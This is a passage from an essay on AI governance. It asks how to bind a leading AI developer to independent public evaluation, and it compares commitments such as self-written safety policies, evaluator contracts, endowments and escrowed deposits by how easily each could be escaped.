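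These incentives are real, but they do not quite give a company a reason to invite public criticism. It might want a favourable report from somebody who looks independent, to calm voters, or a harsh report that stays private, to find its mistakes. Outsiders need harsh public reports. A developer without rivals would have little reason to want those, so it would have to be bound to accept them. The pessimists seem right about a sole leader that can change its terms whenever it likes.

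Commitments differ greatly in how easily a company can escape them.

| Commitment | How a dominant developer could end it | What that would cost |
|---|---|---|
| A safety policy it wrote itself | Publish a new version | Some criticism |
| Access for one evaluator under a short contract | Let the contract expire | Criticism and some public trust |
| A long contract under which a public body picks the evaluators | Break it | Damages and an embarrassing court case |
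| Money already paid to an independent fund | It cannot | The money has gone |
| A legal duty, backed by a power to block models | Persuade legislators to repeal it | A public political fight |

An endowment is the hardest of these to reverse, but it needs to come with a contract for access, because money alone wouldn't guarantee that evaluators could do their work. A court would award little to an evaluator who was shut out, so the developer could deposit a large sum with a third party and forfeit it if an arbitrator found that it had withheld evidence or suppressed a report. By the rule for fines, if a bad report would cost the developer $500 million and the arbitrator had an even chance of catching the breach, the deposit would have to exceed $1 billion.

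A company that already dominated the field would probably not sign such a contract, but one that still had rivals might, because the contract could help it win over customers, staff and governments choosing between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both still have rivals.
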